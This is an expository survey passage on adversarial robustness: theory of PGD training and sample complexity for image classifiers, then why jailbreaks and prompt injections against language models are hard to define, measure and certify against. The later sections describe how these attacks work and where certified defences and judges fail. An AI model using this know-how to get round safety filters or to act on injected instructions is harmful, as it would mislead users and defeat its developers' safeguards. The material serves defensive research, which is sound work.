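Even a fair benchmark covers only the conditions tested. A guarantee for adversarial training itself would have to show that training finds weights with a low worst-case loss on the training data, and that the model stays robust on new data. Theorists have also asked whether a robust model must be less accurate on clean data, which would make a guarantee less useful.

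### Danskin's theorem

Each step of PGD training lowers the loss on a fixed altered image, but the worst image depends on the weights, so it isn't obvious that the step also lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with Danskin's theorem. Suppose the loss is smooth in the weights and a single allowed perturbation of a training image maximizes it. Then, by the theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss on that image with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss with that perturbation held fixed. A small change in the weights may shift the worst perturbation slightly, but near a maximum this shift has almost no effect on the loss.

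If several changes tie for the maximum, the rate at which φ changes in any given direction is the largest of their individual rates. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of them still lowers φ. Their proof shows only that φ rises when the weights move along this gradient, but φ need not fall when they move the opposite way. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample.

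The mistake is easy to see with two weights, u and v, that both start at zero. Suppose two altered images tie as the worst, with losses

1 + 2u + v  and  1 − u + v

The gradient of the first loss is (2, 1). A step of 0.1 against it gives u = −0.2 and v = −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.5 but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.1. A smaller step reduces this increase but doesn't remove it. Lowering v alone would have reduced both losses.

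The right step therefore depends on all the tied inputs, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains when adapting the idea to text models. Latorre and colleagues proposed a training method that accounts for this. On CIFAR-10, it was more stable than PGD training and increased robustness faster early in training. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which they say current theory cannot explain.

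Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but near-ties can cause the same problem. If the second loss in the example started at 0.99, a step smaller than 0.01 would lower the worst-case loss, while a step of 0.1 would raise it to 1.09. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with very similar losses around each image, so near-ties are probably common.

PGD usually finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight update can be misleading if the search falls well short of the maximum. Mądry and colleagues addressed this problem by arguing that any local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region.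 This is correct when there are no ties, but it guarantees progress only against that weaker attacker, and the loss elsewhere in the box could rise at the same time.

### Convergence proofs

Even a perfect descent direction at every step would not guarantee a good final model. The worst-case loss of a neural network is not convex in the weights, so training could stop at a poor solution. Proofs from 2019 and 2020 avoid this problem by assuming very wide networks, which can fit their training data while each weight moves only slightly from its random starting value. Over such small changes, the network's output is almost a linear function of the weights. This makes the loss nearly convex, so gradient descent can reach a low worst-case loss.

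These proofs require a particular initialisation and a minimum width, and they assume the exact worst-case input is available at every step. They bound only the robust loss on the training data. A later proof for two-layer networks covers any width and initialisation, includes the PGD search itself, and bounds the error on new data. However, it assumes the classes are linearly separable and changes the loss that the attack maximises.

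Adversarial training can fail to converge even for linear classifiers if the attacker and the trainer take turns and each optimises fully before the other moves. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved this for a simple model of data with robust and non-robust features in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. For example, suppose a feature equals 0.1 times the label and ε = 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker moves it to −0.2 times the label. The trainer's best response is a negative weight, so the attacker moves the feature to 0.4 times the label, and the trainer switches back to a positive weight. The stable solution is to ignore the feature, but taking turns this way never reaches it. Balcan and colleagues also proved that their game has a unique equilibrium of this stable kind and that it is robust.

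Unlike full alternation, PGD training takes small steps. For a linear classifier, the worst-case loss is convex, and gradient descent on it converges if the steps shrink suitably. The result is therefore more of a concern for full alternation than for PGD training as researchers usually run it.

### A slow margin

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, asked how quickly ordinary gradient descent finds a robust boundary when one exists. Their network has two ReLU units and one input:

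Φ(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

The training data are two points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that once the loss is low enough for both points to be on the correct side, gradient descent with small enough steps approaches this boundary. But for almost every initialisation, the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

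The reason is a mismatch between two parts of the formula for the boundary. Late in training, each unit responds to only one of the points, and the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

The numerator settles at a constant c that depends on the starting weights. The denominator keeps growing, but only roughly like ln(ηt), where η is the step size, because under the exponential loss the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. The boundary is therefore about c/ln(ηt) from the centre, and halving that distance requires squaring ηt. If c = 0.5, the boundary comes within 0.05 of the centre when ηt is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, and within 0.025 when ηt is about e²⁰, or 485 million.

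Smorodinsky and colleagues conjecture that larger networks are unlikely to avoid this, since the same slow dynamics could arise in a part of them. The theorem has little direct bearing on adversarial training because the network trains only on unaltered points. Adversarial training with ε = 0.9 would require the network to classify everything from −1.9 to −0.1 and from 0.1 to 1.9 correctly, which would put its boundary within 0.1 of the centre. The theorem does not establish how long this would take, but adversarial training would not rely on the margin growing as a side effect.

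### Attacks that maximise the wrong loss

Suppose an attack did find the exact maximum of the loss. The result might still not be an adversarial example, because the usual cross-entropy loss measures low probability for the correct class, which is not the same as a wrong answer. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, illustrate this with two possible outputs of a classifier. With ten classes, their example can take the following form:

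| Altered input | Correct class | Strongest rival | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses A, which the classifier still gets right, and misses the adversarial example B. This can happen only with three or more classes. With two, a lower probability for the correct class always means a smaller margin, so maximising cross-entropy and minimising the margin lead to the same input.

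Robey and colleagues propose giving the attacker and the trainer different objectives. For each wrong class j, the attacker alters the input to maximise the logit difference z_j − z_y, where y is the correct class, and then keeps the altered input with the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the input is an adversarial example; otherwise, none exists. The trainer then minimises cross-entropy on that input, because cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms is an upper bound on the error there. Their attack, BETA, runs one search per wrong class, or nine per image on CIFAR-10.

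Robey and colleagues report that BETA matches AutoAttack on strong CIFAR-10 models and that training with it avoids robust overfitting. The resulting models are about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. The wrong objective is probably not the main limit on robustness, since correcting it brought little gain.

They also claim that using cross-entropy for the attack removes all robustness guarantees, which is too strong. Any misclassified input gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the true worst-case loss at an image is below 0.69, no adversarial example exists there. In the table, pushing the worst-case loss below 0.69 would fix B as well as A. This guarantee doesn't apply when the loss stays higher, as it does on many CIFAR-10 images. BETA is also limited because the logit difference is no easier to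 maximise exactly than cross-entropy.

### How much data robustness needs

Low robust error on the training set is useful only if it carries over to new inputs, and robust overfitting shows that it often doesn't. Theorists measure how hard this generalization is by its sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error with a given probability.

Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that training a classifier to be robust can take far more examples than training it for ordinary accuracy. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is y·θ* plus Gaussian noise, where θ* is a fixed vector. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Alignment* that a single training example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy in this model.

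For a concrete case, take 10,000 input values, each with mean +1 or −1 depending on the label and noise with standard deviation 5. A natural linear classifier uses as its weights the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The formula for the worst-case margin of a linear classifier then gives its approximate error:

| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
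|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | below 0.0001% | 71% |
| 10 | below 0.0001% | 0.4% |
| 25 | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. On unaltered inputs, this noise largely cancels across the 10,000 input values, leaving an average margin of about 10,000. But an attacker can shift each input value in whichever direction lowers the margin, so the effects of the noisy weights add up. The weights have an average absolute value of about 4.07, so shifting every value by 0.5 lowers the margin by about 20,300. With 25 examples, averaging reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1, and the attacker can lower the margin by only about 5,800.

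For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly with the square of the noise level. When the noise grows like d^(1/4), where d is the number of input values, ordinary learning still works from one example, but robust learning needs about √d examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any robust learning method needs at least on the order of √d/log d examples, so no other method can do much better.

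Adversarial training can make a model less robust when there is too little data. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) showed this for perturbations that people can see, although adversarial training helped once there was enough data.

### When robust training error misleads

Guarantees in learning theory usually hold for every distribution and depend on the VC dimension of a model class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on d input values have VC dimension d + 1. In ordinary learning, choosing any classifier from the class that makes the fewest training errors is close to the best method, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

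Robust empirical risk minimisation, an idealised form of adversarial training, chooses from a given class the classifier with the fewest worst-case errors on the training set. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) reports that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that this method can fail even when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. For some class of VC dimension 1, every method that must return a classifier from that class fails.

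One construction uses 3m inputs, all labeled 0, whose sets of permitted changes do not overlap. For every choice of m of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that wrongly outputs 1 at a single point in each chosen input's set and correctly outputs 0 everywhere else. No other classifier in the class outputs 1 at those points. The VC dimension is 1 because producing all four combinations of labels on two points would require two classifiers that output 1 at the same point.

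Suppose the data are spread evenly over the 2m inputs where one of these classifiers is robust. The learner gets m examples. It can choose a classifier that is robust on all of them, but that classifier must have m vulnerable inputs elsewhere, and the learner can't determine which unseen inputs belong to the data. At least half of the unseen inputs do, so on average at least m/2 of the vulnerable inputs are in the data. Since the 2m inputs in the data are equally likely, the average robust error is at least 25%, however large m is.

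No two different classifiers in the class err at the same point, so a majority vote of any three different ones is always right. But this combined classifier is not in the class.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that a method of this general kind works for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of permitted changes. Their method uses boosting, which trains classifiers one after another, each concentrating on the mistakes of earlier ones. Their bound on the number of examples grows with the product of the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension. The dual is defined by swapping the roles of inputs and classifiers, and it can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension.

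### Binomial bagging

In 2026 two results removed that gap. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, if the class has VC dimension v and contains a perfectly robust classifier, a robust error of at most r needs only about

C · (v + log(1/β))/r

training examples, where C is a constant and β is the probability of failure. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the target is a robust error within r of the best in the class, and r² replaces r. Both bounds match ordinary learning up to a constant, and they hold for any permitted changes that the learner knows in advance. Montasser had published the same bound for the perfectly robust case slightly earlier, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026).

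Hanneke and Shaeiri call their method binomial bagging:

1. List every subset of the m training examples, including the empty one. There are 2^m of them.
2. Run robust empirical risk minimisation on each subset.
3. Classify each new input by a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

The proof for the perfectly robust case uses a leave-one-out argument. Hanneke and Shaeiri remove one training example, apply binomial bagging to the rest, and check whether the vote is wrong anywhere in the removed example's permitted set. They repeat this for each of the m examples and show that the number of failures is at most 60v, however large m is. Since a new example is no different from a removed one, the expected robust error after training on m − 1 examples is at most 60v/m. For a class of VC dimension 1, this bound is 1% when m = 6,000.

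The bound on q comes from counting subsets:

1. For each failure, pick one altered input on which the vote was wrong. At least half the subsets without that example give a classifier that errs there, which is at least a quarter of all subsets.
2. On average, then, a subset's classifier errs on at least q/4 of the q chosen inputs. For this to be true, at least one sixteenth of all subsets must produce classifiers that err on q/5 or more.
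3. A classifier trained on a subset is robust on every example in that subset. If it errs on q/5 of the chosen inputs, its subset must have left out all the corresponding examples. For any particular pattern of errors, at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do so.
4. The VC dimension limits the number of different error patterns to about (eq/v)^v when q is larger than v.

Together these give 1/16 ≤ (eq/v)^v · 2^(−q/5). As q grows, the exponential term shrinks faster than the number of patterns grows, so the inequality fails once q exceeds 60v. The argument does not depend on the shape of the permitted set, so the result holds for every such set.

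Hanneke and Shaeiri run the method on the first t examples, for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, and take a majority vote of the results. This turns the guarantee on expected error into one that holds with high probability. When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, they also use held-out examples to choose the share of votes needed for a prediction.

### What the sample bounds assume

Binomial bagging needs an exact robust minimiser for each subset. PGD training does not provide one, and for ReLU networks even checking the worst-case error on a single image is NP-hard. The theorem therefore describes how much data is needed, but does not guarantee that a practical algorithm could succeed with that amount.

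The exact method is also impossible to run. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, for example, have about 10^15,051 subsets. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a random sample of subsets is enough, with the number of training runs growing with the dual VC dimension. The runs are independent, so unlike boosting, they can be done in parallel. But the dual VC dimension can be exponential in v, and Montasser proved that some classes require that many runs if the method can use the robust minimiser only as a black box. Robust learning may therefore need no more data than ordinary learning in the worst case but still need far more computation.

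The combined classifier usually lies outside the original class, so the bound does not cover a single adversarially trained network. Hanneke and Shaeiri give a version that returns a member of the class, but only for classes in which some member can replace a clear majority vote. The number of examples needed also grows with how clear the majority must be.

The bound is uninformative for large neural networks. Their VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights, and a WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million. If v were 36 million, 60v/m would stay above 100% until there were more than 2 billion examples. A better constant would help, but even ordinary VC bounds are too loose to explain why large networks generalise on unaltered images.

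This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, which concerns one unusually easy distribution. In the example with 10,000 input values, ordinary learning needs one training example and robust learning needs between 10 and 25. Both are far below the worst-case requirement for linear classifiers, which is on the order of 10,000/r for both kinds of learning. Requiring robustness can therefore greatly increase the data needed on a particular distribution without changing the worst case over all distributions by more than a constant factor.

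Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying the idea with ordinary adversarial training, in the hope of reducing robust overfitting. One could train several networks on random halves of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Their theorem gives some reason to expect an improvement, but it does not cover approximate training, so only experiments can show whether this works.

### Robustness and clean accuracy

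Some distributions force a choice between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues gave an example in 2019. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and noise with standard deviation 1. Adding up the weak features predicts the label with 99.87% accuracy. But an attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature to the distribution it would have under the opposite label.

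Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of unaltered inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of them, so the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of the inputs where the two conflict. The attack makes the weak features misleading, and they then conflict with the strong feature on 95% of inputs. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. Using only the strong feature gives 95% clean and robust accuracy.

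*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers, but the argument above does not use linearity, so a more flexible model would not help.

In other cases, the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from the model class. Morris and colleagues cite a result by Nakkiran, who constructed a problem on which linear classifiers cannot be both robust and accurate, and proposed that robustness conflicts with simplicity. A similar example has 40,000 features, each equal to the label 51% of the time and to its opposite otherwise, and the attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.1. The sum of the features predicts the label almost perfectly, with an average margin of 800, but the attacker can lower this margin by 4,000, so the sum fails under attack. A linear classifier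 that uses only one feature is robust but has 51% accuracy. A nonlinear classifier can undo the attack without losing accuracy by rounding every feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up.

Photographs at ε = 8/255 seem closer to Nakkiran's case, because people can still classify the altered images. An accurate and robust classifier therefore probably exists, even if training has not found one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results also fit this view:

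| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Accuracy under 20-step PGD after PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 92.7% | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Ten times wider | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points in the wider network and 13.3 points in the narrower one, and the wider network is slightly more robust.

Part of the loss may also come from the training procedure. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images that an attack could make it misclassify with a perturbation of at most a tenth of the usual ε. Reducing the perturbations on these images during training barely affected robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing them on the other images greatly lowered robustness. The small effect on the first group is plausible, since an image so close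 to the decision boundary is unlikely to become robust at the full radius. The results suggest that some of the accuracy lost in standard adversarial training could be recovered with little loss of robustness.

Morris and colleagues proved a more general result in October 2026, for two classes and with no limit on the model class. They compare the classifier with the lowest robust error at radius ε to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. They assume that the two classes' densities vary continuously and differ more clearly farther from the Bayes boundary. The distance between the two classifiers' decision regions is then at most proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners.

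In one example, two Gaussian classes on a line have means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, and the class at −1 makes up 80% of the data. The Bayes boundary is at 0.693, and the most robust boundary is at 0.693/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1 the boundary moves by 0.077 and clean error rises from 11.21% to 11.25%, while at ε = 0.2 clean error is 11.42%. The rise is small because inputs near the Bayes boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class, so moving the boundary slightly adds little error. Under the same conditions, the extra error generally grows with the square of the distance that the boundary moves.

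The theorem requires continuous densities, so it does not rule out a conflict like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' example, where the strong feature takes only two values. Even for smooth data, the theorem gives a rate with an unspecified constant, and a given ε may not be small enough for the bound to be useful.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), which barely falls below 1 for CIFAR-10 even at ε = 0.01. The new rates don't get worse with dimension, but their constants usually do, and for smooth boundaries the constant grows in proportion to d. The theorem also concerns exact minimisers over all possible classifiers and does not cover the networks that PGD training finds. For a finite training set, the result by Morris and colleagues requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, which is more than 10^6,900 images for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

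## Why the problem is harder for language models

Theorems and benchmarks for image classifiers assume that every input has a correct label and that an attacker can make only certain changes to it. Neither assumption holds for language models. They accept almost any text and reply with text, and developers want every reply to be safe. Researchers mostly study two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page.

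Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for images, and that another decade of research may bring little progress. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also took part in the 2020 re-evaluation of image defences.

### Defining and judging harm

An attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier succeeds if the predicted class differs from the label, whereas an attack on a chatbot succeeds if the reply is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. In early studies, researchers searched the replies for particular phrases. Most now ask a second language model, the judge, to decide whether a reply is harmful.

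Judges make mistakes. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless, and that attackers can fool judges too. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

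These errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 2% of replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It then reports a success rate of 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the replies it flags are harmless. If a defence halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 5.9%. The judge can also understate the success rate if the defence uses a similar output filter. The reported rate can then be close to zero even though the filter lets through every harmful reply that both of them miss.

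A safety score also needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness, because a chatbot that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't have this problem, since a classifier that always gives the same answer scores only 10%. People use chatbots for so many tasks that no single test set can show whether a defence has made a chatbot less useful.

Some benchmarks also combine different kinds of failure. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that counts reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models may do it without any attack. A combined score therefore reflects the developer's aims as well as the model's robustness.

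Success is easier to define for some prompt injections, although the attacker can still write anything. If the attacker wants an agent (a model that can use tools) to send an unauthorised email, software can check whether the agent sent it.

### Inputs without a natural bound

Image researchers needed a perturbation radius because the correct answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct label, so a classifier that changes its answer hasn't made an error. A harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt was, so jailbreak researchers have no original input that the attacker must stay close to, and they almost always let the attacker use any text.

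Some threat models go further and let the attacker fine-tune the model or remove parts of it. This would make no sense for an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to give wrong answers. But an attacker may want information that a language model already holds, and may not care whether the model still works well for other tasks.

Even when attackers may use any prompt, some successes shouldn't count. For example, a user who gives a model harmful text and asks it to repeat it learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for which prompts are valid attacks.

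For a given list of harmful goals, true robust accuracy would be the share that an attacker could not achieve with any text, whatever its length. Testing can show that a goal is achievable, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

### Searching over text

PGD works well on images because a small step in pixel values usually changes the loss smoothly. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), with nothing halfway between them. Replacing one token can change the meaning of the whole prompt, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of the replacement.

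The number of possible texts is not the main obstacle, because PGD effectively searches much larger sets of images. The ε = 8/255 box around a CIFAR-10 image can contain 17^3,072 images, or about 10^3,780, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^100 sequences of 20 tokens.

Text attacks also lack a good objective because no formula measures harm. Automated methods usually maximise a proxy instead, such as the probability that the reply starts by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find better attacks than these methods. With images, automated search was far better than people. A benchmark that relies on human experts is hard to repeat because their skill and effort vary. The agent-designed attacks in *Claudini* suggest that automated search may be catching up, at least for testers with full access to the model.

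Weak search also removes a useful check on evaluations. An attack that can change an image without limit should succeed, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Attacks on language models already have no limit, but Schwinn and colleagues note that automated ones often fail even against undefended models. When such an attack fails against a defended model, researchers can't tell whether the defence worked or the attack was too weak.

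Schwinn and colleagues expected few independent re-evaluations of language-model defences because testing them takes so much computation and human effort. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that none of the 12 published defences they tested was robust to stronger adaptive attacks. They warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, which had no unified evaluation procedure. Many of these researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so smaller groups may still lack the resources for such tests.

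### Hosted models

Many of the most important language models run only on their developers' servers, and developers can change them without notice. A researcher who repeats an experiment may therefore be testing a different model, or the same model with a new filter. Schwinn and colleagues describe 2023 attacks that researchers developed on open models and that also worked on proprietary ones. Some of the proprietary models soon resisted these attacks, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become more robust in general or only blocked those attacks.

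Models with public weights avoid this problem, but results can still depend on the software version, the numerical precision and the template that formats a conversation. The models are also large. According to Schwinn and colleagues, the smallest ones in benchmarks have more than 7 billion parameters, almost 200 times as many as a WideResNet-28-10. Kaulen and colleagues gave every training method hundreds of tuning trials on small image networks. Doing the same for language models would take far more computation.

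### Adversarial training for language models

The most direct approach is to train on known attacks. Developers collect prompts that made a model misbehave and train it to refuse them. In simplified form, the objective is

min over θ of the average, over collected attacks a, of L(θ, a, refusal)

For image models, the trainer minimises the loss on the worst input in a stated set. For language models, the trainer minimises the average loss over a list of prompts, and a low average does not guarantee a low loss on prompts outside the list. Developers can run new attacks on the updated model and add the successful ones to the list, which is closer to PGD training. But the search for new attacks is weak, and there is still no stated set of prompts whose worst case it approximates. Training also has to include ordinary requests, or the model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

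The other approach, latent adversarial training, looks more like the image case. A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers and transforms these vectors layer by layer. The attack changes the vectors instead of the text:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h(x) + δ, y) ]

Here h(x) stands for the vectors at some layer for prompt x, δ for the change to them, and y for the desired reply. The vectors are continuous, so PGD can search for a harmful δ. The inner problem also has a bound.

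However, the ε-ball around h(x) does not match the set of prompts an attacker can type. Many points in the ball correspond to no text, so training may defend against inputs that cannot occur. A reworded prompt can also produce vectors far outside the ball, so even an exact solution of the inner problem would not bound the loss on real prompts. For images, by contrast, the box contains every permitted input. Latent training may still help against unforeseen attacks, but only tests on real text can show whether it does.

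*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) is an attempt to reduce the computation. It finds the perturbations on a reduced copy of the model that keeps the most important neurons, and it avoids updating every parameter. This makes latent training more practical, but the worst perturbation for the reduced copy may not be the worst for the full model.

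Rando and colleagues list two other common defences, external filters and random changes to the prompt. They argue that none of these approaches lets researchers formally measure the security of the resulting system. Certificates for text are a partial exception.

### Certificates for added tokens

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a method called erase-and-check. It uses a safety filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. To protect against up to d tokens added at the end of a harmful prompt, it does the following:

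1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so the method rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original. The proof holds regardless of how the attacker chose the tokens.

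Certified accuracy is thus at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% with the language model Llama 2 on 520 prompts, and 100% with a small trained classifier on 120. At 95% confidence, the classifier's true rate could be as low as 97.5%. Unlike certified accuracy for images, these figures do not fall as the attacker's budget grows.

A larger budget means more filter runs and more chances to reject a safe prompt. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version still accepted 97% of safe prompts. The number of runs depends on where the added tokens may appear. For a 20-token input and d = 6, the filter checks 7 versions if the added tokens must be at the end, 106 if they may form one block anywhere, and 60,460 if they may be scattered. For a 50-token input, the scattered case requires about 18 million checks. Kumar and colleagues measured an average of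 28 seconds per prompt for the scattered case with d = 6, even with the small classifier.

The certificate applies only if the harmful request is still in the prompt, word for word. If an attacker rephrases it, deleting parts of the prompt cannot recover the original. The certificate also covers only the filter's classification, so it does not help with harmful requests that the filter would miss even without an attack.

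### Certificates for changed tokens

Randomized smoothing can cover replaced tokens if it hides part of the text instead of adding Gaussian noise. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, show the model random selections of k of a prompt's N tokens and take a majority vote on whether to refuse. If an attacker changes r tokens, a random selection misses all of them with probability

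ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. In those cases the model sees exactly the same text as before. The attack can therefore lower the winning answer's share of the vote by at most 1 − ρ and raise the other answer's share by the same amount. The result is safe if the original lead is more than 2(1 − ρ).

The largest possible lead is 1, so to meet this condition for even one changed token, the method must hide more than half of the tokens (ρ > 1/2). To certify five changed tokens in a 100-token prompt, it can show the model at most 12 tokens at a time.

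Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and certification algorithm use a required lead of 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. In their preferred setting, where the model sees 70% of the tokens, they report an average certified radius of about 15 tokens. Under the condition in their proof, that setting cannot certify even one changed token, so the reported radii are not valid guarantees.

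Hiding more text makes the model less useful. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, Cheng and colleagues measured 68.3% accuracy when 90% of the tokens were visible and 34.2% when only 10% were.

Similar certificates exist for text classification. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certify predictions against a number of word substitutions, such as synonyms. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced tokens, and describes this as only a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning with one edit, and a faithful paraphrase may replace every word.

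### Guarantees that depend on the attack

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's replies. Its original guarantee relied on the assumption that a jailbreak always stops working once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing a small probability that the attack still works, which defenders estimate from test attacks.

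How well majority voting works depends heavily on how fragile the attack is. If each of 11 copies independently stops a jailbreak with probability 80%, the majority vote stops it 98.8% of the time. If each copy stops it with probability 20%, the vote stops it only 1.2% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. Because the attacker chooses the jailbreak, a probability estimated from old attacks may not apply to a new one. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found that published guarantees offer no assurance when their assumptions about an attack fail, which can happen when the attack uses fluent rephrasing or spreads requests over several turns.

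Smoothing defences remain attractive because they can work without access to a model's weights. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents one for any language model, including closed ones, and gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general.

### Paraphrase and conversation

Certifying a model against every paraphrase would require a definition of the set of paraphrases. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) instead uses a finite list of edits declared in advance. It measures how far each edit moves the text's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. Edits that preserve meaning should move the embedding only slightly, while a negation or a changed quantity should move it further. Without the second requirement, a useless system that gave every text the same vector would pass. The certificate does not cover wordings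 that are not on the list.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) instead certifies a toxicity classifier for every point in a small box around a text's embeddings. As in latent adversarial training, nobody knows which paraphrases of the text, if any, have embeddings inside that box.

These methods certify classifiers or measures of similarity. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which studies corrupted training data, gives two reasons why free text is harder to certify. Changing one generated token affects the probabilities of all later ones, and a certificate that requires identical output would count harmless rewording as a failure. Both difficulties also arise when the attacker controls the prompt.

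Conversations add a further problem. According to *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), earlier certificates cover only single turns, and defences against gradual escalation or persuasion mostly lack formal guarantees. The paper proposes combining bounds across turns. In the simplest case, if the chance of a harmful reply were at most 1% at every turn, whatever had come before, the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten turns would be at most 9.6%. But the 1% bound would have to hold after every possible conversation, which is again an unbounded set of inputs.

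Benchmarks have a similar gap. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, found no benchmark that tests agents against attacks that build up over several sessions, for example through an agent's stored memory.

### Smaller problems with measurable answers

Schwinn and colleagues propose that some research should study parts of the problem that are easier to measure instead of the full problem. For example, they suggest testing a single, narrow kind of failure, such as whether a model uses slurs when told to. Detecting a slur is much easier than judging harm in general, and the results depend less on a judge's opinions.

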